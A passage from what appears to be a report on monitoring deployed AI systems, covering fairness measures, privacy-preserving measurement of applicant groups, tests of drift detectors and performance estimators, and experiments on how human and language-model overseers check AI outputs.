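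An overseer who sets tight limits on all of these measures would therefore face an alarm that no repair could clear. The conflict is less serious when the groups reoffend at similar rates. If 48% of group 2 reoffended instead of 30%, its false positive rate would be 18.5% and all three measures would meet a tolerance of 5 points. The recorded reoffending rates may also be misleading, for instance if the police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct.

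The indicator should depend on which mistake does the most harm and who suffers it. In hiring, the main harm to applicants is the rejection of suitable people, which suggests monitoring the true positive rate. For defendants, the main harm is a false high-risk label, which suggests monitoring the false positive rate. A manager who weighs a score against other evidence needs scores that are equally calibrated across groups. An organisation should record its choice before it sees the results, because when measures conflict it can often find one that makes its system look fair.

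### When nobody has recorded the groups

An employer that has not recorded its applicants' groups can estimate them from a proxy, such as a surname or postcode, but errors in the proxy distort the measured gap. Suppose a proxy correctly identifies 90% of native speakers and 80% of other applicants, and its mistakes are unrelated to the system's decisions. In the original batch of 1,000, it would give true positive rates of 83% and 70%. The measured gap would be about 14 points instead of 20. An employer that knew the proxy's error rates could correct for this.

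The correction fails if the proxy's mistakes are related to the system's. Suppose the system's true positive rate is 45% for the half of the 120 suitable non-native speakers who have strong accents, and 85% for the rest. A proxy that recognises only strong accents would count the others as native speakers. The measured rates would then be 45% and 85%, a gap of 40 points. Without a sample of people whose group is known, the employer cannot tell whether its proxy exaggerates or hides the gap.

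A voluntary survey avoids guessing, but the people who answer may not be representative. If half of the suitable applicants who passed respond but only a fifth of those rejected do, the measured gap in the same batch is 11 points. If these response rates are reversed, the measured gap is 27 points. Low response also reduces the sample. If 30% of applicants respond, whether or not they passed, the margin of error after ten weeks at 100 applicants a week is 17 points instead of 10.

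Applicants may also hesitate to tell a prospective employer their ethnicity or religion, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, propose a solution based on multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. It works as follows:

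1. The recruitment site sends the applicant to a page run by an independent third party, which receives a pseudonymous identifier for the applicant.
2. The applicant states their group or declines. The third party's software turns the answer into a number, with −1 for people who decline.
3. The software adds a random number to this code and sends the sum to the employer. The third party keeps the negative of the random number. The software then deletes the code and the random number.
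4. The two parties' computers jointly calculate the fairness measures from the two shares and the employer's records of scores and decisions. They reveal only the totals for each group.

If an applicant's code is 2 and the random number is 5,731, the employer holds 5,733 and the third party holds −5,731. The two shares add up to 2, but neither party can work out the code from its own share. The employer also receives a share for each person who declined, so it cannot tell who took part. For crossed groups, the computers multiply the hidden indicators for each group, which are 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so the product is 1 only for people who belong to both groups.

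This protection works only if the employer and the third party follow the procedure and do not pool their shares. The totals can also reveal an applicant's group if a dashboard updates them after every applicant, because anyone could compare the figures before and after. He and colleagues recommend minimum numbers of candidates to make the statistics more reliable, and these minimums would also help with this problem. Differential privacy instead protects individuals by adding random noise to the totals, but this makes small groups even harder to measure.

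The proposed dashboard shows a margin of error for each group's rate, which would be about 16 points for a rate of 65% based on 36 people. The dashboard also averages results across departments or companies in two ways, because a single average can hide a problem. If one department with 1,000 applicants has no gap and four departments with 50 applicants each have gaps of 20 points, an average weighted by applicants gives a gap of 3 points, while an average that counts every department equally gives 16.

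He and colleagues tested the calculation on a large European job platform, where it processed about 1.8 million applications to 8,429 job offers in 46 minutes. The test used only age and gender, which some candidates had already provided, and the platform itself acted as the third party. The test therefore shows that the calculation is feasible at this scale, but not how many applicants would disclose more sensitive information to an outside body. He and colleagues propose asking for consent only after candidates know the result, so that nobody feels pressured to agree. They leave open how knowing the result affects people's willingness to answer, which can distort a voluntary survey.

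Multi-party computation also does not establish which candidates were suitable. He and colleagues consider it infeasible to label candidates by hand across many job offers, and expect large platforms to rely on algorithmic matching scores to decide who counts as qualified. They warn that this can build bias into the definition of "qualified". The measured gap could then be smaller than the real one, as with supervisors' ratings that overlook suitable people in one group.

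## Tests of monitors on recorded and simulated data

Formulas for detection delay and false alarms hold only under their assumptions, so researchers also test monitors on data for which they already know the correct result. They introduce a change into recorded or simulated cases, or replay a change that really happened, and compare the monitor's alarms or estimates with the known result. Most of the tests below date from 2026.

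### Alarms without any change

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with Adult Income, a public collection of about 30,000 American census records. Every daily batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. One of the five detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts an input's values into bins and compares the old and new share of cases in each bin, usually with an alarm threshold of 0.2. Another was a classifier trained to tell new records from old ones. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm.

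| Cases per day | PSI | Classifier | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Much of the problem with PSI comes from chance variation in small batches. With ten bins and a large reference set, this variation alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 cases, just under the limit, and 0.045 for 200. An employer who ran PSI on each week's batch of 50 applicants could expect frequent alarms even if the applicant pool had not changed.

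The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did much better, but it raised fewer false alarms than it should have. A single daily test at the 5% level would normally give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, so the low rate may not carry over to other data. Singh also reports that dividing the significance level among the inputs cut false alarms substantially, but the paper's full results list identical counts with and without this correction at every batch size.

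Singh then introduced drift by raising the ages in the data by between 5 and 20 years over ten days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the drift on up to 90% of days and the classifier on at most 46%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which had also given very few false alarms, almost never detected it at its default settings. A vendor who advertises a low false alarm rate should therefore also state which changes the detector found.

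Detectors that monitor a model's errors instead of its inputs can be just as prone to false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) tested one such detector, DDM, on simulated streams in which nothing changed. At its default settings, DDM gave a false alarm in 80% of runs.

### When the inputs change but accuracy does not

Tests confirm that a detector using only inputs misses concept drift. In *What Changed?*, a classifier that compared old and new inputs found changes in the inputs within 1,000 cases. It missed every change in SEA and STAGGER, two standard simulated streams with concept drift.

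A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm about a harmless change. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) looked for this mistake in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. The researchers used a model, without retraining it, to label each image as tumour or normal. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference. The other two used Hamamatsu and Philips scanners, and the researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each.

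All four drift measures rose far above their normal variation at both hospitals, but performance fell at only one. The performance measure was AUC, the chance that the model gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random normal one. AUC fell by about 0.25 at the hospital with the Hamamatsu scanner and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the one with the Philips scanner. Yet one drift measure, the Mahalanobis distance, rose more at the Philips hospital, to about 270 times its normal level, compared with about 130 times at the Hamamatsu hospital.

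The model's confidence was a better guide. Its predicted probabilities clustered around 50% at the Hamamatsu hospital and were more clearly separated at the Philips hospital. But this is in effect a comparison of two hospitals, because all 20 batches from each share the same scanner and staining.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested the same distinction on chest X-rays with more kinds of change. They altered 2,000 images in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness, and ran them through two public diagnostic models. One monitor tracked the models' internal representation of the images, and another tracked five of the diagnostic outputs. Across the two models, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each gave one or two false alarms in 30 windows.

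To find out what these alarms meant, the researchers shifted the model's internal representation only in directions that its final layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor in none. The shifts were no larger than those caused by ordinary image changes, so an overseer could not have dismissed them as unusual.

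Output monitoring is not always the more sensitive method. Badea and colleagues also altered the models' representations to add fixed amounts to their outputs. In the two original models, these additions set off five of six representation alarms and three of six output alarms. In two further models with different designs, they set off no representation alarms, while the output monitor caught all four of the larger additions.

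The researchers also tested whether the signals could predict how much harm a new kind of image change would do. They first measured harm by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome. Guessing the average harm seen with other kinds of change gave an error of 0.0148. Using the shift in the average predicted probability reduced the error to 0.0068, but the representation signals did no better than the guess. When the researchers measured harm by loss of AUC instead, the best representation signal's error was 43% smaller than that of the guess, while the probability signal's was 63% larger. An organisation therefore has to decide which kind of deterioration it wants to detect before choosing a signal.

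The two original models had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The two further models exceeded 0.75, and the harmless changes produced the same result with these models.

### How close performance estimates come

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* tests MOVAL, a tool that adjusts a model's confidence class by class, on six tasks in 6,572 test settings. Of the three classification tasks, two use everyday photographs, with some classes made rare and 95 types of artificial corruption. The third uses skin lesion images, with a model trained on one collection and tested on seven from other institutions.

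The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the estimated and true values for these three tasks. Precision is the share of positive outputs that are correct, and F1 combines precision with the true positive rate.

| Measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| True positive rate | 19.4 | 15.8 |
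| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The estimates of accuracy are close enough to be useful. They are typically off by 3 points, so if the invented hiring system's error rate rose from 14.4% to 20%, an overseer would often still notice the rise. The estimates of the true positive rate are much too rough for comparing groups. If the estimate for each group were off by 16 points, an overseer could easily miss the 20-point gap between native speakers and other applicants, or see a gap that did not exist.

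MOVAL did better at segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or lesion on a scan. Its average error in estimating F1 was 3.4 points for two-dimensional heart images, against 7.1 for the best earlier method. For three-dimensional brain and prostate images it was 7.7, against 16.1. However, the researchers used a different combination of estimators for each task and measure, and a hospital without labels would struggle to know which combination suits its scans.

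According to the paper, the tool suits changes of scanner or imaging protocol but is less reliable when the patients are different, when experts change how they label cases, or when the positive class is very rare. In an extreme test, the new data contained only the two rarest of ten classes of photograph. Adjusting confidence by class cut the average error in estimated accuracy from 27 points to 22, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful in monitoring. The researchers recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift is severe.

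Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, present FRAP, a method to guard against a model that is confidently wrong. FRAP blends the monitored model's predictions with those of CLIP, a general image model, and measures how well the monitored model's predictions match the blend. They tested it on 18 sets of shifted images, ranging from handwritten digits to satellite photographs.

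FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the next best method and about 8.5 for average thresholded confidence. Each of the top two methods was the most accurate on six of the 18 sets, so the difference between them is slight. FRAP's error also varied widely between sets. On naturally shifted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, it was 2.1 points, while the lowest error of any earlier method was 7.0. On handwritten digits it was 12.4 points, against 2.0 for a simple correction of the model's own confidence.

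Li and colleagues also tested the method with random predictions in place of the general model's. The average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than that of average thresholded confidence. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the second opinion contributes less than the method's rationale implies.

### Population changes mixed with data faults

In business data, a fault in the software that prepares the inputs can look exactly like a change in the customers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* demonstrates the difference with a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops because people are listening less, more of them will leave. But it can also drop because the software failed to join two tables and entered zeros, even though the subscribers have not changed.

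The researchers used real subscriber data to create one situation in which the population had changed, another in which only the recording had changed, and a mixture of both. They compared importance weighting, which assumes the first kind of change, with optimal transport, which assumes the second. The figures are average errors in the estimated F1, in points.

| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
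|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Failed join | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works when its assumption is right, but otherwise its estimate is worse than repeating last year's figure. When both changes happen at once, neither method is useful.

The proposed remedy uses records that data pipelines already keep, such as whether a join succeeded. It reproduces each fault on old cases with known outcomes, reweights those cases to match the present population, and then runs the model on them. The researchers injected missing values, stale data and altered codes into twelve public benchmark datasets and into data about subscribers, taxi trips and loans. With missing values in the subscriber data, the method's average error in estimating accuracy was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no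 change. For F1 in the loan data with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error than the method, at 2.9 points against 3.4.

These results depend on the researchers specifying for the method which faults they had injected. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became steadily worse as the researchers specified fewer of the faults.

A team can also know about a fault without knowing whether it matters. In a simulated 12-week run with five faults, the failed join was the most conspicuous fault in week 6 and affected many subscribers, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little. A changed payment code mattered more. By week 12, refreshing the stale listening data would have lowered F1.

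### Fairness monitors

In simulated hiring, researchers decide how unfair the employer is, so they know what a fairness monitor should detect. In the stream-based tests by Baumeister and colleagues, an unfair system accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, and a fair one accepted 50% of both. The alarm limit was a gap of 10 percentage points. The monitor raised no alarm about the fair system and raised one constantly about the unfair system from about the 85th time point.

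Part of the delay was deliberate, because the monitor pulled each group's early estimates towards 50%, with a weight of 24 cases. Even without chance variation, the estimated gap would not have passed 10 points until the system had judged more than 12 women. The injected gap of 30 points was also very large. The invented hiring system in the earlier sections has a gap of 8 points in selection rates, so this monitor should not raise an alarm about it however long it runs.

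The monitor's settings strongly affect its results. One simulation covered 2,000 rounds of assigning university seminar places, with 100 applicants per round, using several allocation methods. With a 10-point limit and a weight of 80, a lottery set off 187 times as many alarms as a procedure that actively balanced men and women. With a weight of 30, it set off about 6 times as many. A lottery has no preference for either sex, so many of its alarms reflect chance.

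Baumeister and colleagues also replayed real records from Broward County, Florida, of COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. The monitor waited two years after each assessment to check whether the person had reoffended. Less than a month after the first outcomes were complete, it detected that the false positive rates of Black and White defendants differed by more than 10 percentage points, and the gap stayed well above the limit. The researchers consider the two-year wait minor for a tool that stays in use for years. But the assessments in the data date from 2013 and 2014, so the alarm would have come in early 2015, after all of these defendants had been scored.

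Computing speed is a much smaller obstacle. The monitor was faster than both an ordinary database and one designed for data streams. The ordinary database needed over 100 seconds to check the more complex of two fairness rules for 500 applicants. Loading data can take longer than analysing it. FairMon, the later tool, took 111 minutes to fetch one day of Instagram's moderation decisions from the EU's public database. Selecting only the relevant records on the server cut this to eight minutes.

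A CUSUM chart can track a fairness gap just as it tracks an error rate. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested one on 21 models from eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending and education. Narla first corrected each model by setting different cut-offs for different groups to equalise their selection rates, then simulated a shift that moved the gap 60% of the way back to its original size. The chart added up the amount by which the gap exceeded 11 points and raised an alarm when the total passed 10.

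The alarm sounded within two steps of the start for nine models, because the correction had never brought the gap below 10 points. It sounded seven or eight steps into the shift for another five, but all five use the same law school data, so they are closer to one successful test than to five. The alarm never sounded for the other seven models. This was correct for six of them, because the gap stayed below 10 points throughout. For the seventh, which predicted school results, the gap reached about 13 points, but the simulation ended before the total was high enough to trigger the alarm.

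Small groups distorted some of the alarms. The measured gap was the difference between the highest and lowest groups, and the criminal justice test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model that predicted income from census data set off an immediate alarm, but leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people reduced its gap from 37 points to 8, which met the 10-point standard.

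### Changes nobody injected, responses nobody tested

Injecting a change into the data is the only practical way to measure how long a monitor takes to detect a change and how often it misses one, because researchers then know exactly when the change began and how large it was. Running the monitor on unchanged data gives its false alarm rate. These results apply only to the changes and data tested, and can differ sharply elsewhere. In four of the image collections that Li and colleagues used, FRAP's error averaged 8.3 points on artificially corrupted images and 5.9 on natural variations, while the next best method's error averaged 3.3 and 6.3. A buyer who saw only the results for artificial corruption would choose the method that does worse on natural variations.

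In week 8 of the simulated run on the streaming service's real data, the model's performance fell sharply, and the proposed method missed it. The fall also occurred without the five injected faults, so none of them caused it. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the previous week, and the researchers could not establish why. Outcomes arrived 37 days late, so an overseer who trusted the method's estimate would not have learned of the problem for more than a month.

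A good detection score is also weak evidence that the response to an alarm helps. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined 29 combinations of model, detector and dataset, using models that learn from a continuous stream of data. More correct alarms were associated with a higher error rate in 12 combinations and a lower one in only two. Such models often restart their learning after an alarm, so repeated alarms about one change may make them lose useful knowledge. The finding is tentative, because the researchers counted alarms as correct even when they came as many as 200 cases before the change, and the result shifted considerably when they altered this rule.

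Correcting a fairness gap can also do damage. One of Narla's lending models originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the ratio was 0.97, which would look like a complete success on a dashboard. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4% and twice the true rate. Part of this increase occurred because the correction also changed the goal for choosing cut-offs. Across all the models, the correction widened the gap in three of the four cases where it had initially been below 5 points.

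All these responses were automatic. Singh warns that engineers who receive too many false alarms begin to ignore them or switch the monitor off, but no engineer took part in the simulation. The test therefore cannot show whether anyone would still have investigated a genuine alarm after 30 false alarms in 30 days.

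## Experiments with people who check AI outputs

When a monitor raises an alarm or a system marks an output as doubtful, a person usually has to decide whether something is wrong. Researchers study how well people do this by showing them outputs of known quality and recording which ones they reject. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. These studies are better evidence of how checking fails than of how often it fails at work.

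### Sensitivity and criterion

Langer and colleagues propose analysing the overseer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect physical signals such as faint tones. The theory assumes that outputs vary in how wrong they look to the overseer. Faulty outputs look worse on average, but some sound outputs look worse than some faulty ones. The overseer rejects any output that looks worse than some threshold.

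Two numbers describe the overseer. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average faulty output and the average sound one, in standard deviations, and it measures how well the overseer can tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. A positive *c* means that the overseer needs a lot of evidence before rejecting anything, and a negative *c* means that a little is enough. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas. With *H* for the hit rate (the share of faulty outputs that the overseer rejects), *F* for the false alarm rate (the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects) and *z* for the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve:

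*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Suppose an overseer rejects 70% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. Then *z*(0.70) is 0.524 and *z*(0.10) is −1.282, so *d′* is 1.81 and *c* is 0.38. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, this overseer catches 35 and misses 15, but also rejects 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 27% of the rejections are justified.

Accuracy alone hides the difference between the two numbers. If half of all outputs were faulty, the same overseer would be right 80% of the time, and so would a colleague who caught 90% of faulty outputs and rejected 30% of sound ones. Both have a *d′* of 1.81, but the colleague's *c* is −0.38. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises research on AI aids for measuring only accuracy and agreement with the AI, which can miss a shift in people's thresholds. It compares aids that recommend an answer with aids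 that help people test hypotheses, and finds that the second kind keeps thresholds close to their level without AI.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. An overseer should reject an output if its appearance is more typical of faulty outputs than of sound ones by at least this factor:

(sound outputs ÷ faulty outputs) × (cost of rejecting a sound output ÷ cost of missing a faulty one)

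The table applies this rule to an overseer with a *d′* of 1.81 who checks 1,000 outputs.

| Faulty outputs | Cost of a miss, relative to a wrong rejection | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 35 | 99 |
| 50 | 19 | 41 | 174 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The overseer in the example, with a *c* of 0.38, is therefore behaving sensibly if a missed error is about ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. If the provider then makes the system ten times as reliable, the best policy is to approve almost everything, and the overseer catches only one error in five (last row), even though their ability to spot errors and how bad each mistake is have not changed. A low catch rate on a very reliable system does not prove that the overseer is careless. This is a prediction of the theory, and testing it on people would take long sessions with very few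 errors.

In a short test, an overseer may also catch every planted error, which makes the hit rate 100% and *z* infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, so five hits out of five become 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%.

### Recognising unfair decisions

To count hits and false alarms for unfair outputs, researchers need an agreed standard of fairness. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) first taught participants one. Their experiments concern decisions by a fictional panel of supervisors, not an AI, but the participants' job closely resembles an AI overseer's.

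In the first experiment, 247 people recruited online learned how a company awards pay rises. They saw employees' scores on three criteria and predicted each decision until they got 18 out of 20 in a row right. Nobody told them the rule, which was that an employee deserved a rise if the average score was above 3.5. The participants then learned of complaints about bias. They reviewed 256 close calls, now with names and portraits, and flagged those that needed further scrutiny. In 64 cases the decision was unjust, because the panel had refused a rise to half of the deserving women and granted one to half of the undeserving men.

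The average *d′* was 1.66 and the average *c* was 0.15, which corresponds to people flagging about 75% of unjust decisions and 16% of just ones. A second experiment with 487 people gave similar figures. People can therefore recognise unfair decisions quite well when they know the rule and have all the relevant scores. But one in four of the decisions they judged was unjust. If only 50 in 1,000 decisions were unjust, the same rates would produce about 38 correct flags and 155 false ones.

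Participants were much more willing to flag a refusal than an award. In the first experiment, the difference in *c* was 0.52, while sensitivity was about the same for both. An average participant would catch about 83% of unjust refusals but only 66% of unjust awards, and would wrongly flag 24% of just refusals but 11% of just awards. The difference in *c* was less than half as large in the second experiment. An overseer with this tendency would be slow to notice a system that disadvantages one group by being lenient to another.

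Participants' expectations about the victim also affected what they flagged. They were somewhat more likely to flag a refusal if the employee was a woman and an award if the employee was a man. When Jakob and colleagues reversed the panel's bias so that it favoured women, this tendency almost disappeared but did not reverse. Participants' ratings after the 256 decisions showed that they had noticed the direction of the bias, but they had not entirely given up their initial assumption.

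### Biased advice in hiring and lending

In most workplaces the overseer sees the AI's recommendation before deciding, and the recommendation may influence the decision. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. The score widened the racial disparity in the participants' decisions under some conditions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

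In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more for choosing one who had done well.

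The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first decided without AI. The second saw grades from a "generic" AI that included gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use those two inputs.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

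The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce the nationality bias, and the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians. Weak reliance gives little protection against a biased system, because small effects on each choice add up. If an AI always preferred the man and people followed it 55% of the time, they would choose 55 men and 45 women from 100 mixed pairs. No single choice would look odd, and the ratio of women's to men's selection rates, 0.82, would meet the four-fifths rule.

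In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), people followed biased advice much more closely. The study gave 528 online participants in the United States simulated AI recommendations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Choosing both White men therefore meant leaving out one of the other two qualified men, and vice versa. The table shows how often White candidates made up the majority of those chosen for well-paid jobs.

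| Recommendations | AI favours White candidates | People favour White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants almost exactly reproduced the AI's moderate bias towards White candidates, which was modelled on the behaviour of three real language models. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, says in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases unless these were obvious. The results suggest that people resisted even obvious bias only a little, since they still followed the most extreme recommendations about nine times in ten. Participants who called the recommendations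 poor also followed them. Their preference for White candidates fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs.

These figures probably overstate how far a recruiter would follow a biased system. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the recommendation to choose among them. Each participant also saw only one moderately and one severely biased set of recommendations, and so had no chance to notice a pattern. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had more information to base their decisions on, because their applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score. These professionals also had money at stake.

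Other evidence shows that people correct some of a system's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored the gender fairness of recruiters' shortlists, with higher scores for fairer lists. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Shortlists that recruiters chose from those recommendations scored 0.791, and those they made by searching for candidates without AI scored 0.813.

In all three sets of results, the outcome with oversight lay between what the AI recommended and what people chose unaided. This suggests that overseers were doing something closer to averaging the two than to detecting errors. It would explain why the recruiters, whose own choices were fairer than the AI's, improved the shortlists, and why the Commission's professionals moved from favouring women to favouring men when the AI favoured men. Overseers who detected errors would follow a fair AI more than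 an unfair one, but Gaudeul and colleagues found no such difference.

If oversight works like averaging, it helps least when the people and the system share a bias. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a workshop on two real cases from welfare and health care. Participants concluded that both systems had been built on the biased intuitions of the people who were later supposed to check them. This made it hard for those people to recognise the unfairness.

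### Automation bias and inaccurate outputs

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, is much older than AI. Laux and Ruschemeier trace research on it to settings such as aviation and list technical, psychological, social and normative causes that can interact. Researchers have also documented the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system's good advice. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rates of agreement in their study as aversion.

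In signal detection terms, automation bias can take two forms. An overseer may notice that an output looks odd but approve it anyway out of trust in the system, which reflects a high criterion for flagging faults. Or the overseer may barely look and so fail to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, which is low sensitivity. Jakob and colleagues argue that training people to spot signs of discrimination makes sense if the problem is sensitivity, whereas a problem with the criterion calls for correcting their beliefs about how common discrimination is.

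In early experiments, people with AI advice were more accurate than people without it. Later experiments found that people with AI usually did worse than the AI alone, partly because they could not recognise its mistakes, according to the review of earlier work in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's output made people more willing to accept its advice but no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations that went beyond stating the AI's confidence could leave trust unchanged and make decisions worse.

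A person who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer independently, so agreement alone does not show over-reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculates how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. Someone who switches in 60% of both kinds of case is relying on the AI without telling good advice from bad. A 90% agreement rate could hide this if the person's first answer usually matched the AI's.

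An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the check worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect. The researchers recorded what participants did on screen, where they looked and how their bodies responded. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, others never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some had such evidence but misread it. A clearer display would help only the last group, because the others needed to know what to test.

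### Language models as overseers

Some organisations now use a second AI to check outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such overseers respond to reasoning traces, which are a system's own written accounts of its steps. All five overseers were language models, so the results are not direct evidence about human overseers, though the method would work equally well with people.

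The models checked 19 restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation came in a correct version and in one that broke a single requirement, and the customer reviews shown always included the one that exposed the error. The researchers kept the evidence the same and varied the trace. The overseeing model saw no trace, a short summary, a step-by-step account, or an account with an added claim that the requirement at issue had been double-checked. The experiment produced 4,551 usable judgments.

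Confident traces did not make the models miss more errors, at least when the evidence was in plain view. The models caught about 99% of errors without a trace and all of them with the longest traces. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, however, the false alarm rate rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a step-by-step account. Sensitivity (*d′*) hardly moved, from 2.42 to 2.66, while the criterion (*c*) fell from −0.94 to −1.59. This means the models became more inclined to report errors without becoming noticeably better at telling right from wrong.

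Models differed greatly. One open-weight model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, so it rejected nearly everything, while two Anthropic models changed little. The open-weight model was also about as confident in its wrong rejections as in its correct acceptances, so filtering by confidence would not have removed its mistakes.

Labelling each review with the restaurant's name sharply reduced false alarms. Without the labels, about 60% of the models' stated reasons for wrong rejections were that the reviews could not be matched to a restaurant. This reason disappeared with the labels, but false alarms still increased with longer traces in the three open-weight models.

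Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of all outputs are faulty, a detailed trace is worth its extra false alarms only when a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If 5% of outputs are faulty and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the threshold rises to nearly 300 times, because there are far more sound outputs to reject wrongly and far fewer errors to catch.

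### Many outputs and little time

Experiments usually tell participants to judge every case, but overseers at work often can't do that and have to choose which cases to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed how people make this choice in four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of students' answers to two exercises. There were 41 answers per exercise, which left less than 15 seconds for each answer.

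Most participants started by grading everything again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon realized that they would not finish. One participant remarked that they still had to read and assess every answer, and comparing the marks was extra work. People reported feeling frustrated, bored, stressed or useless. One group blamed the layout of the answers, which looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits.

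After reflecting, participants proposed checking only some answers. They would look at those with no points or full points and at unusual ones, where they expected the AI to do worst. Some wanted to concentrate on students who were about to fail. Others suggested starting with the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check.

These strategies save time but introduce biases of their own. One participant concentrated on answers with full points, which can only be corrected downwards, and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, reasoning that a few extra points do no harm. The first participant would have graded the same exams more strictly than the second. The second also had, in effect, a different criterion for each direction of error, much like the people who flagged refused pay rises more readily than unjust awards.

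A targeted check also gives no information about the answers nobody chose to check, so an organisation still needs a random audit to find the AI's error rate.

### Which aids have experimental support

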